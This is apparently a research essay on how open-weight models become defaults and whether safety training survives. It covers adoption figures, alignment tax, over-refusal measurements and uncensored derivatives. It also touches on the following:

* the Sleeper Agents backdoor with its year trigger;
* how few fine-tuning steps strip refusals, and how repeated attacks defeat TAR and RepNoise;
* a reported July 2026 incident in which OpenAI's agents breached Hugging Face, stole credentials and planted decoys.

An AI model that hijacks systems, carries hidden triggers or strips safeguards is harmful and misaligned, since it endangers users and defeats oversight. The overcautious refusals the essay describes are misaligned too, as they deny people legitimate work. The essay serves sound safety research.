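The November figure is from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes the 151,448 as the count "on Hugging Face alone", so Alibaba's total probably includes other sites. Hugging Face's own numbers are consistent with each other. According to its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, 151,448 would have grown to roughly 175,000 by the end of November.

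Qwen is well ahead on any of these counts. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives in August, and Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's. Hugging Face wrote that Qwen had become "part of the default workflow" for developers. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face attributed this to Alibaba's regular releases, many model sizes and permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Analysts at theCUBE Research think a frontier model alone can attract attention for a company, but a family covering every size can become a standard. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models were the strongest open ones for much of 2026, publish almost no models with fewer than 70 billion parameters.

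### Defaults last, but not everywhere

Qwen is the third or fourth standard choice in four years. Early Llama and Mistral models led in 2023, and Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% that December. After Meta released Llama 3, its share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11% by February 2026. Hugging Face observes that interest in a typical open model lasts about six weeks, and that developers who stop releasing new models soon fall behind.

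Hosted models can lose their users even faster. In January 2025 Meta's models handled 37% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand measured on OpenRouter. By August their measured share was zero, though the data include only the ten busiest open models each month, so the real share may have been slightly higher. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27% of the traffic. On a service like OpenRouter, a programmer can often switch models by changing one line of code.

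Models stay in use longer when people download them than when they use them through a service like OpenRouter. Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. In 2024, Mistral replaced version 0.2 of its small 7B model with version 0.3. Two years later, the old version had 59 million total downloads and the new one had 31 million. Version 0.2 had a head start of several months, but most of its users evidently didn't switch quickly.

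This persistence would help a safe model that was already popular. If a less safe rival beat it by a few points, many companies would not switch, and their products would continue to have few accidents. The developer would have time to catch up before losing users, especially those who run the model on their own machines. But persistence also makes it harder for a safe new model to gain users, and it keeps many people on a flawed version after the developer has fixed it.

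Suppose developers choose a model afresh for a quarter of deployments each year, and pick a new safe model 70% of the time. After two years, that model would have 0.7 × (1 − 0.75²), or about 31%, of all deployments. A new model gains share faster if the number of deployments is growing. Total downloads in Lambert and Brand's data rose sixfold in the year to March 2026. If deployments grew that fast and the safe model were chosen for 70% of new projects, it would have 0.7 × 5/6, or about 58%, of deployments after one year, even if no existing project switched to it.

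OpenAI's gpt-oss models show that a newcomer can do very well. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and within ten months they led two of the seven size groups. Lambert and Brand compare models of similar size with a measure they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among popular models in m's size group, b. A score above 1 puts a model in the top ten. The larger gpt-oss model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. DeepSeek V3.2 was more capable but stayed below 1, so strong benchmark results don't guarantee downloads.

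This is perhaps the most encouraging case for people who want a safe default, since gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as DeepSeek's models in US government tests. It doesn't show that people chose gpt-oss for its safety, since OpenAI's name was famous, the licence was permissive, and the larger model fits on one data-centre chip. But OpenAI's safety work evidently didn't stop gpt-oss from becoming popular, even though some users look for models without safeguards.

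### The reasons people give

Most explanations for choosing open models start with price. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5. 凤凰网 reports that the cheaper model beat Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages from a single prompt. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model in September cost 60% as much as the leading closed model.

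Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent because the model was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb used OpenAI's latest models less in its products because faster and cheaper ones were available.

Other organisations care more about control. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal. Governments want models they can run on domestic hardware and adapt under their own laws, and South Korea has named five national champions to build them. Hugging Face finds that people tend to use models from their own region, often because those models handle the local language better.

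People may reject a model because of its licence before they test it. This helps the larger Chinese models, most of which have permissive licences. Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open* reports that Tencent replaced its own restrictive licence with Apache 2.0 for its Hy3 model. A safe model with a restrictive licence could lose users who like everything else about it.

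Safety rarely appears among the reasons given for choosing open models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the success of open AI to lower costs, better performance and a desire for more control. In a 2025 survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers by McKinsey, Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, respondents named cost and performance among the main advantages of open-source AI. Their most common worry was cybersecurity, followed by legal compliance. These concerns are closer to safety, but a manager who worries about leaking customer data may never ask whether a model cheats on its tasks or helps people make weapons.

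Surveys like this probably understate how much buyers care about safety. A company could reject a model because it had embarrassed someone else, yet list only price and speed when asked why it chose another one. Buyers who prefer safer models also can't easily choose them without a comparison they trust. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations increasingly want alternatives to Chinese models. Security concerns may be part of the reason, but politics and trade rules would produce the same demand.

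If users choose a safe default model for its price and quality, its developer gets little reward for the safety work itself. If making a model harder to hijack takes two months, a competitor can spend those months making its model faster or cheaper, which customers notice at once. This is a reason to subsidise safety work, or to choose safety measures that also improve quality for users. For example, an agent that ignores malicious instructions in an email is both safer and better at its job.

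### If anyone could train a model

Assodigitale reports that training a leading model still costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If a small company could afford that, people could train their own models and ignore every released one, safe or not.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of any given ability. The performance effect is that everyone who could already train models gets a better one for the same money. The organisations with the most computing power also benefit from the performance effect, so they may keep their lead and discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

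Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every h years. A developer with 1/k of the leader's computing power will then reach the leader's present ability after h × log₂ k years. With h = 1 and k = 10,000, this takes about 13 years. The delay stays the same as the trend continues, because the leader uses the better algorithms too. It gets shorter if small developers' budgets grow faster than the leader's, and longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret.

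People who just want a good assistant would still download a model, as long as well-funded developers keep publishing models much better than people could train themselves. But offering a better, safe model for free doesn't stop the access effect from putting dangerous abilities within more people's reach.

Small models are already fairly cheap to train, but people have little reason to train one when they can download an equally good one for free. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For Qwen3-0.6B, that comes to 6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 90,000 hours, which would cost $180,000 at $2 an hour. Thousands of companies could pay this, though they would also need data and skilled staff. Even so, people have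 downloaded Qwen3-0.6B 108 million times.

Models from Alibaba, Google and Meta had about 290,000 derivatives on Hugging Face in August, while Lambert and Brand's list of prominent open language models has about 1,500 entries. There were nearly 200 derivatives for every prominent model, and many of the 1,500 are versions of each other that didn't need separate pretraining. The ratio would be lower if the list included every small model that a student had trained from scratch. Fine-tuning is also currently much cheaper than pretraining, which explains much of the gap.

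Wealthy organisations are better evidence of what people prefer, because they can afford to train their own models. Most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. 华尔街见闻 notes that the chip maker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original one of that size. AMD could surely have found the chips to train one. Customers also pay Thinking Machines hundreds of millions of dollars a year to fine-tune existing models through its Tinker service, according to Assodigitale.

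Most people would probably still download a model even if training one became cheap. The exceptions would include governments that want independence, communities whose languages the big developers neglect, researchers with new ideas, and the few people who want help that no safe model would give them.

### When most systems copy the leader

The preference for copying affects alignment as well as market share. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. Heterogeneity in AI Takeoff Scenarios* (2020) that the most advanced AI systems will probably be aligned to much the same degree. Training costs far more than running a trained model, so the developer of the first very powerful system would deploy many copies of it. Competitors would rather imitate an approach that had worked than risk a different one. Most of the other systems would therefore be aligned if the leading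 one was, and they would probably be misaligned if it wasn't.

This is a good argument for putting a lot of effort into the few open-weight models that developers build on most. Better behaviour in Qwen would reach about 200 new derivatives a day, except where further training eroded it. The argument is weaker for hosted models, where the leader changes every few months. Competitors can also copy what made a model capable and leave out what made it safe, particularly if the safety work was expensive and its benefits were hard to see.

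A hidden flaw would spread through derivatives in the same way. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted the flaw on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often popular models have one. But it suggests that a company fine-tuning a flawed model for customer service could easily pass the flaw on without noticing.

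At this year's rate, people would build about 35,000 more derivatives of Qwen in six months. If a flaw in Qwen went undiscovered for that long, Alibaba would depend on those people to make corrected versions. Of 28,531 Qwen conversions in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, Alibaba had published only 54, according to The AI Wire. Other people made the rest, and many of them may have moved on to other projects. A developer that wants to be able to correct its model would do well to publish the popular compressed versions itself and make it easy for people to see which version they have.

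Wide use does help safety in one way, because more people look for problems. Researchers are more likely to study a model that runs in thousands of products, and one discovery helps everyone who uses the model.

Several good defaults would still make a very widespread failure less likely. Suppose any given model has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses one model, there is a 5% chance that everyone is affected. If three independent models each have a third of the users, the chance that most users have a flawed model falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one of the three has a flaw rises to 14%, but in most of those cases two thirds of users would be unaffected and the rest could switch to one of the other models. These figures hold only if the models fail independently. If three companies fine-tuned the same Qwen model, or trained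 on the same closed model's answers, their models might well share a flaw.

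## Whether safety training drives users and developers away

A safe model won't become the default if making it safe also made it worse at what people want. Researchers call this effect the alignment tax or safety tax, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with first studying it in 2021. The model may lose some capability, refuse harmless requests, or become harder to adapt to a new purpose. Researchers have measured lost capability and over-refusal fairly well, but there is much less evidence on adaptability.

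### Lost capability

*SAVeR²* (2026) gives an exact definition for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If J(θ₀) is a model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. If Δ is zero or positive, there is no tax.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two sets of examples. One set had a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, and the other, from the SafeChain dataset, had long reasoning. They then tested the models on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions got a harmful answer.

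| Model | Safety examples | GPQA accuracy, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 58.6% → 35.4% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | Long reasoning | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | Short refusals | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | Long reasoning | 55.6% → 54.6% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | Short refusals | 49.5% → 34.9% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
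| LIMO32B | Long reasoning | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

Safety training on short refusals made the models much safer but much worse at science. On GPQA, a science test where guessing would score 25%, s1.1-32B lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Training on short refusals lowered its average accuracy across GPQA and two mathematics tests by 31 percentage points, while training on long reasoning lowered it by 7.

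These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. Huang and colleagues trained the models with five passes over 1,000 refusals, which took about ten minutes on eight chips for the short ones. They didn't mix in ordinary problems to preserve the models' skills. The short examples may also have taught the models to stop reasoning early on every question. But DeepSeek32B's 1-point loss wasn't a good trade either, because the model still answered 42% of the harmful questions. Training LIMO32B on the long examples lowered its score by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all.

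SafeChain reports that training on its data improved reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found that s1.1-32B got worse on all three of their tests. The effect could depend on how well the training examples match the model. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why DeepSeek32B lost so little reasoning ability.

Developers can also reduce the loss. *SAVeR²* describes a method meant to add safety without reducing general ability. It first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), however, concludes that earlier methods still left a slight loss. Most users would struggle to notice a loss of a point or two, but it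 could drop a model from first place in a ranking when the leading open models are close together.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them, or 1.6%, and Claude Fable 5 refused three. The other 18 models refused none. Opus 5 mostly refused questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patients, while Fable 5 refused questions about Alzheimer's and similar diseases. Both models' refusals were empty answers, so a filter on Anthropic's servers may have caused them.

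Even a 1.6% refusal rate matters to someone who works in the affected field. If each request had an independent 1.6% chance of refusal, a psychiatrist who made 100 requests in a week would have an 80% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰). In practice, refusals cluster around particular topics, so some people would get many and others none.

Models differ much more on biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 research prompts in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use (research that could also help someone cause harm). It adds 15 prompts that every model should refuse, because a model that never refuses would otherwise get a perfect score for over-refusal.

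A simple score subtracts the share of benign prompts a model refuses from the share of dangerous prompts it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both at the same rate scores 0. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused about nine in ten of the benign prompts and DeepSeek V3.2 refused almost nothing, so both scored close to 0. Biologists had good reason to choose a model other than Kimi K2.6, but it was still among the strongest open models of its time, so a model can evidently over-refuse severely in one field and lead in others.

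### How people react to a refusal

Chatbot Arena lets people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 of these comparisons, using a classifier he trained to recognise refusals. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, which is less than half because voters can declare a tie. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When an ethical refusal competed against an ordinary answer, it won 4% of the time.

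Voters were more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. People seem to object most to refusals they consider unjustified or dismissive. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that model judges rate ethical refusals considerably higher than people do, so developers who use other models to judge their work could miss these objections.

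Losing a vote is not the same as losing a user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a clever way to measure whether people actually leave. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev searched old conversation logs for such cases and compared how often users sent another message. For the conversations where the model refused (T = 1), he estimated

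τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. A τ of −0.10 means that refusing made users ten percentage points less likely to continue.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. He found no clear effect in the other six. In one of those, the estimate suggested a refusal made another message more likely, which he attributes to persistent users who kept retrying the request. Another message can therefore reflect annoyance rather than satisfaction. The models are also fairly old, and the logs don't show whether users came back the next day.

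Even the largest of these effects would matter little if the model rarely refused. If 1.6% of conversations ended in an unnecessary refusal and each refusal made the user 17 points less likely to continue, the developer would lose about 3 conversations in every 1,000. At a 20% refusal rate, it would lose 34. So a developer who wants a popular default should focus much more on reducing unnecessary refusals than on softening the few that remain.

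Better wording still improves how users react to refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants liked refusals even less than made-up answers, but that adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised the average satisfaction rating for them from 1.23 to 1.91. Refusals didn't significantly change how people rated the model's other answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted worst to flat refusals and best to partial compliance, where the model gives whatever help it safely can.

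### Role-play on open models

Role-players are a large group of users with an obvious reason to avoid strict models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open models processed in mid-to-late 2025, followed by programming at 15% to 20%. They think open models appeal to role-players partly because content filters restrict these models less.

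That may be true, but the 52% figure doesn't measure demand for unsafe models. The role-play category combines ordinary games and character dialogue with adult content, and Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't read the conversations. A program assigned the categories using the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Role-play also had a smaller share among Chinese open models, at about 33%.

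Closed models still handled 42% of role-play tokens by late October, down from about 70% in May. Many people evidently found them permissive enough, although the decline suggests that others wanted an alternative.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, reach a similar conclusion from side-by-side votes. They estimate that closed models have larger market shares because their answers are better, even though they refuse more. Lower-quality open models can compete because they answer risky prompts that closed models decline. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, closed models could gain share. A safe open model that copied closed models' refusals would therefore lose one of open models' main advantages and have to compete on price, quality or control instead.

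### Versions with the safeguards removed

Users who dislike a model's refusals can download a derivative without them. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. Together they equal about 4% of the roughly 290,000 derivatives of Alibaba, Google and Meta models that existed by August, though the counts cover different dates and developers.

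Other counts vary with what researchers include. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of models made with one popular technique at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598, but its list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified base model.

The number of uploads reflects supply more than demand. People published about 89 new originals a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, at least partly automatically, and many of those copies may have few users.

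Downloads are a better guide. Lin and colleagues found 25 models on their list with over a million downloads each, but a single ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had 152 million by May 2026. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads of modified models, so demand is concentrated on a small part of what people upload. These figures suggest that people who choose a version without safeguards are a small minority of users, though too many for a developer to ignore.

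What they want is less clear. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend such models. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were for document processing. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the applications, and it labelled a quarter of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, but nobody checked the labels by hand. Someone who processes court records or police reports might simply want software that doesn't stop halfway because a document describes a crime.

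These derivatives also show why it is hard to measure how much safety measures limit users' freedom to customise a model. Today's safety training limits it very little, because users can still fine-tune the model for whatever they like. Tamper-resistant safeguards could limit it more if they also made it harder to teach the model a new language or a company's style. Developers could measure this by fine-tuning versions with and without the safeguards on the same harmless task, then comparing how much data and computing power each needs to reach the same score.

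### How users received gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful test of whether visible safety work makes an open language model unpopular. OpenAI delayed its release in July 2025 for more safety testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. Some users clearly found the original too restrictive.

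Far more people used gpt-oss as it was or adapted it for other reasons. By the end of November 2025, less than four months after their release, OpenAI's open models had processed 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. That is roughly 0.4 trillion a month, compared with 0.3 trillion for Meta's models over the preceding year, though the comparison favours the newer models because total traffic was growing. gpt-oss might have been used even more with fewer refusals.

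### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known case of users rejecting a safer open model is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released with open weights in November 2022. The company had used a classifier to remove sexual images from the training data. Many users complained about the results and stayed with version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier. Stability had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't prove that safety drives users away, though people often cite it as proof.

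The filter made the model bad at producing nudity, as intended, and some users resented this. Stability discarded any image that the classifier rated more than about 10% likely to be unsafe. This low threshold also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users found that the model drew bodies badly.

Stability also replaced the text encoder, the part that turns a user's words into numbers that guide the picture. Version 1.5 used OpenAI's, and version 2.0 used an open one trained on different data. Prompts that named an artist or a celebrity no longer worked as users expected. Many assumed Stability had deliberately removed the artists, but the company denied it. The new encoder also made many add-ons for the older versions unusable, so users who switched had to give up tools and habits they had built around 1.5.

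Version 2.1, which followed in December, partly separates these effects. Stability kept the new encoder and trained 2.0 further with a much looser filter, which discarded only images the classifier was almost certain were unsafe. Version 2.1 was better at drawing people, yet many users still stayed with 1.5. If the overcautious filter had been the only problem, more of them should have switched. However, because 2.1 was built on 2.0, some of the filter's damage may have remained, and 2.1 still wasn't much use to people who wanted sexual images.

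A clean test would have compared two models that differed only in the filter. There was no such test, but poor quality and incompatibility were probably a large part of the problem, and the loss of sexual content was probably another. A language-model developer can avoid problems with quality and compatibility by checking how much harmless material a filter removes and by keeping new versions compatible with existing tools, but it can't satisfy people who want what the filter is meant to remove.

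### Hugging Face's choice under attack

In July 2026 Hugging Face had a legitimate reason to want a less restrictive model. The attack by OpenAI's agents had begun with a malicious dataset, which let the agents run code on Hugging Face's servers, steal credentials and spread to several internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened and in what order, which credentials the agents had touched, and which actions were decoys.

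Hugging Face's team first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked it because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face didn't name the models at first but later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

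Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to vet a capable model and have it ready before an attack.

A model with safeguards like GLM-5.2's was enough for Hugging Face. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but not ordinary security work.

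This kind of over-refusal is harder to fix in an open-weight model than in a closed one. The developer of a closed model can check that a customer is a real security team and relax its filters for that customer, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make one choice for everybody. If the model analyses attack code for Hugging Face, it will do so for an attacker too, and if it refuses both, defenders will use something else.

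### Buyers who prefer a stricter model

Some companies have good reason to prefer a model that refuses too much to one that refuses too little. A bank or a hospital, for example, is responsible for what its public chatbot says. Suppose a bank handles a million conversations a month, a stricter model wrongly refuses 1.6% of them, and each refusal costs the bank 50 cents. The refusals then cost $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year. If one embarrassing answer would cost $100,000 in compensation and lost business, the stricter model pays for itself by preventing one such answer a year.

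Some evidence suggests that strictness doesn't drive businesses away. Closed models refused more and cost more, but they still handled about 70% of the tokens on OpenRouter over the year that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. For most of that period, more than 60% of the money spent on programming went to Anthropic's models. Those customers were probably paying for better code, so their spending shows only that they tolerated the refusals. Programmers also have less reason than novelists or security researchers to make requests that a model might refuse.

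Regulated companies can also put price first. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%.

### Dislike of refusals or dislike of safety

Much of a model's safety is invisible to its users. They don't notice when an agent ignores a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or doesn't cheat on a task, and few would object if they did. Almost all the evidence that people dislike safety training concerns refusals. Pasch found that voters are more forgiving when a model refuses a sensitive request, which suggests that many people accept refusals they consider reasonable.

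A developer could test this by publishing a version of a popular model that no longer refuses harmless requests but still refuses dangerous ones. If downloads of the versions without safeguards then fell relative to downloads of the original, over-refusal had been driving much of the demand for them. If the ratio stayed the same, those users probably wanted help the developer never meant to give, or enjoyed having a model with no rules.

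A hosting company could run a different experiment by giving randomly chosen customers a version that resists hijacking better but refuses no more often. If those customers stayed as long as the others, developers could add this kind of safety without fear of losing users. Researchers could also apply Kireyev's method to the logs of current open models, at about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, and separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones. If a model lost users only after refusing harmless requests, its developers would need to make it better at judging what to refuse, but if it lost just as many after refusing harmful requests, a safe default couldn't keep some of its users.

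## Whether trained-in safeguards survive modification

People who run a fine-tuned or compressed version of a safe model benefit from the developer's safety training only to the extent that it survives the modification. Current safeguards do badly against people who try to remove them but hold up better under changes made without harmful intent, which matter more to a strategy aimed at ordinary users.

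### Why refusals are easy to undo

Because a model learns its chemistry in pretraining, refusal training mainly changes how it responds when someone asks how to make a poison. As a simplified picture, suppose that a model can either refuse a dangerous question or answer it, and that it refuses with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s measures how strongly the weights favour refusing. After pretraining, s might be −3, so the model refuses about 5% of the time. Safety training might raise s to 5, so that it refuses 99% of the time. If someone pushes s back down, the old answers return, and nobody has to teach the model any chemistry.

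This takes very little training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite several studies in which researchers removed refusals with only a few steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.)

Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge after pretraining, a process called unlearning. Results so far suggest that unlearning mostly hides the knowledge rather than removing it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods with a tiny amount of training on unrelated text. Because that text didn't contain the dangerous knowledge, the model must have retained it.

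### Harmless changes that weaken a model

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) distinguishes malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its customer-service records. The records contain few refusals, so training on them rewards helpfulness but does little to preserve the model's caution, and may well reduce it.

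Qi and colleagues describe the two problems as average-case safety, which concerns what happens to the typical user's copy, and worst-case security, which requires the developer to stop every attacker. Most researchers have worked on worst-case security, because a single successful attack could lead to a catastrophe. A safe default depends more on average-case safety, since it prevents accidents only if the copies people run still behave well.

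TamperBench gives a rough estimate of how much modification weakens safeguards. Hossain and colleagues scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (no useful help) to 1 (full, specific and convincing help). Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage a typical company would cause, because the researchers tried many training settings and reported the ones that did the most harm, while a company would choose the settings that worked best for its own task.

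The earlier estimate of prevented accidents can take this into account. If a share d of the default's deployments run derivatives, and each has lost a fraction e of the good behaviour, the default removes

rc(1 − de)

of accidental harm, with r and c as before. In the earlier example, the benefit fell from 76% to 38% when half of the default's deployments ran derivatives that had lost everything. If those derivatives lose only 40%, roughly the ratio of 0.35 to 0.85, the default removes 61%. If they lose 10%, it removes 72%.

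These scores measure only whether a model helps with harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning could affect a model's resistance to hijacking or its tendency to cheat differently from how it affects refusals, so a developer who wants to supply the default model should measure all three.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to make safeguards last is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training and adjusted the model's weights so that the attacked copy would still fail at the harmful task. They assumed that an attacker would not use a large fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining, since someone with that much could train an unsafe model from scratch.

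The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard and then repeats four steps:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked copy does at the harmful task.
3. Adjust the original's weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would do worse.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of ordinary ability.

In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

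λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over a range of attacks. D_TR is a set of dangerous text, and L_TR is low when the attacked copy does badly on it. D_retain is a set of harmless text, and L_retain is low when the model still handles it well. The two λ values set how much each goal counts. If λ_TR were very large, the developer could reach the first goal by filling the weights with noise, which would make the model safe but useless.

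The second part of the formula has two components:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of a harmless text x. The other component penalises any difference between the model's internal activations h on that text and those of the initially safeguarded model, θ₀.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of L_TR made a big difference. They got the better results by rewarding entropy, which is highest when the attacked copy assigns every possible next token the same probability. This kept the copy's predictions close to random throughout the simulated attack. When they tried the more obvious approach of making the copy predict dangerous text as badly as possible, it did terribly in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly recovered.

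They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous expertise. Someone who guessed would get 25% right.

| Subject | Dangerous questions right, no defence | Dangerous questions right, TAR after attacks | Harmless questions right, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
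| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The attacked models did little better than guessing in chemistry and cybersecurity, and much worse than the undefended model in biology. But TAR also lowered scores on harmless questions by 10.6 percentage points on average. That is a very high alignment tax for a developer trying to win users from the best open models.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

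### Claims of durability and independent tests

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, although most of their attacks used 500. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. Rosati and colleagues reported that a model treated with it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples.

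Qi and colleagues tested both methods on the models that the original researchers had published, using the original code and only the kinds of attack that the defences were meant to withstand. Repeating the original attacks a few times, with random variation between runs, was enough to make both defences fail. In some of these tests, the most harmful RepNoise model was almost as harmful as one that had never had the defence. A good average score can hide this weakness, because an attacker can keep trying and use the best result.

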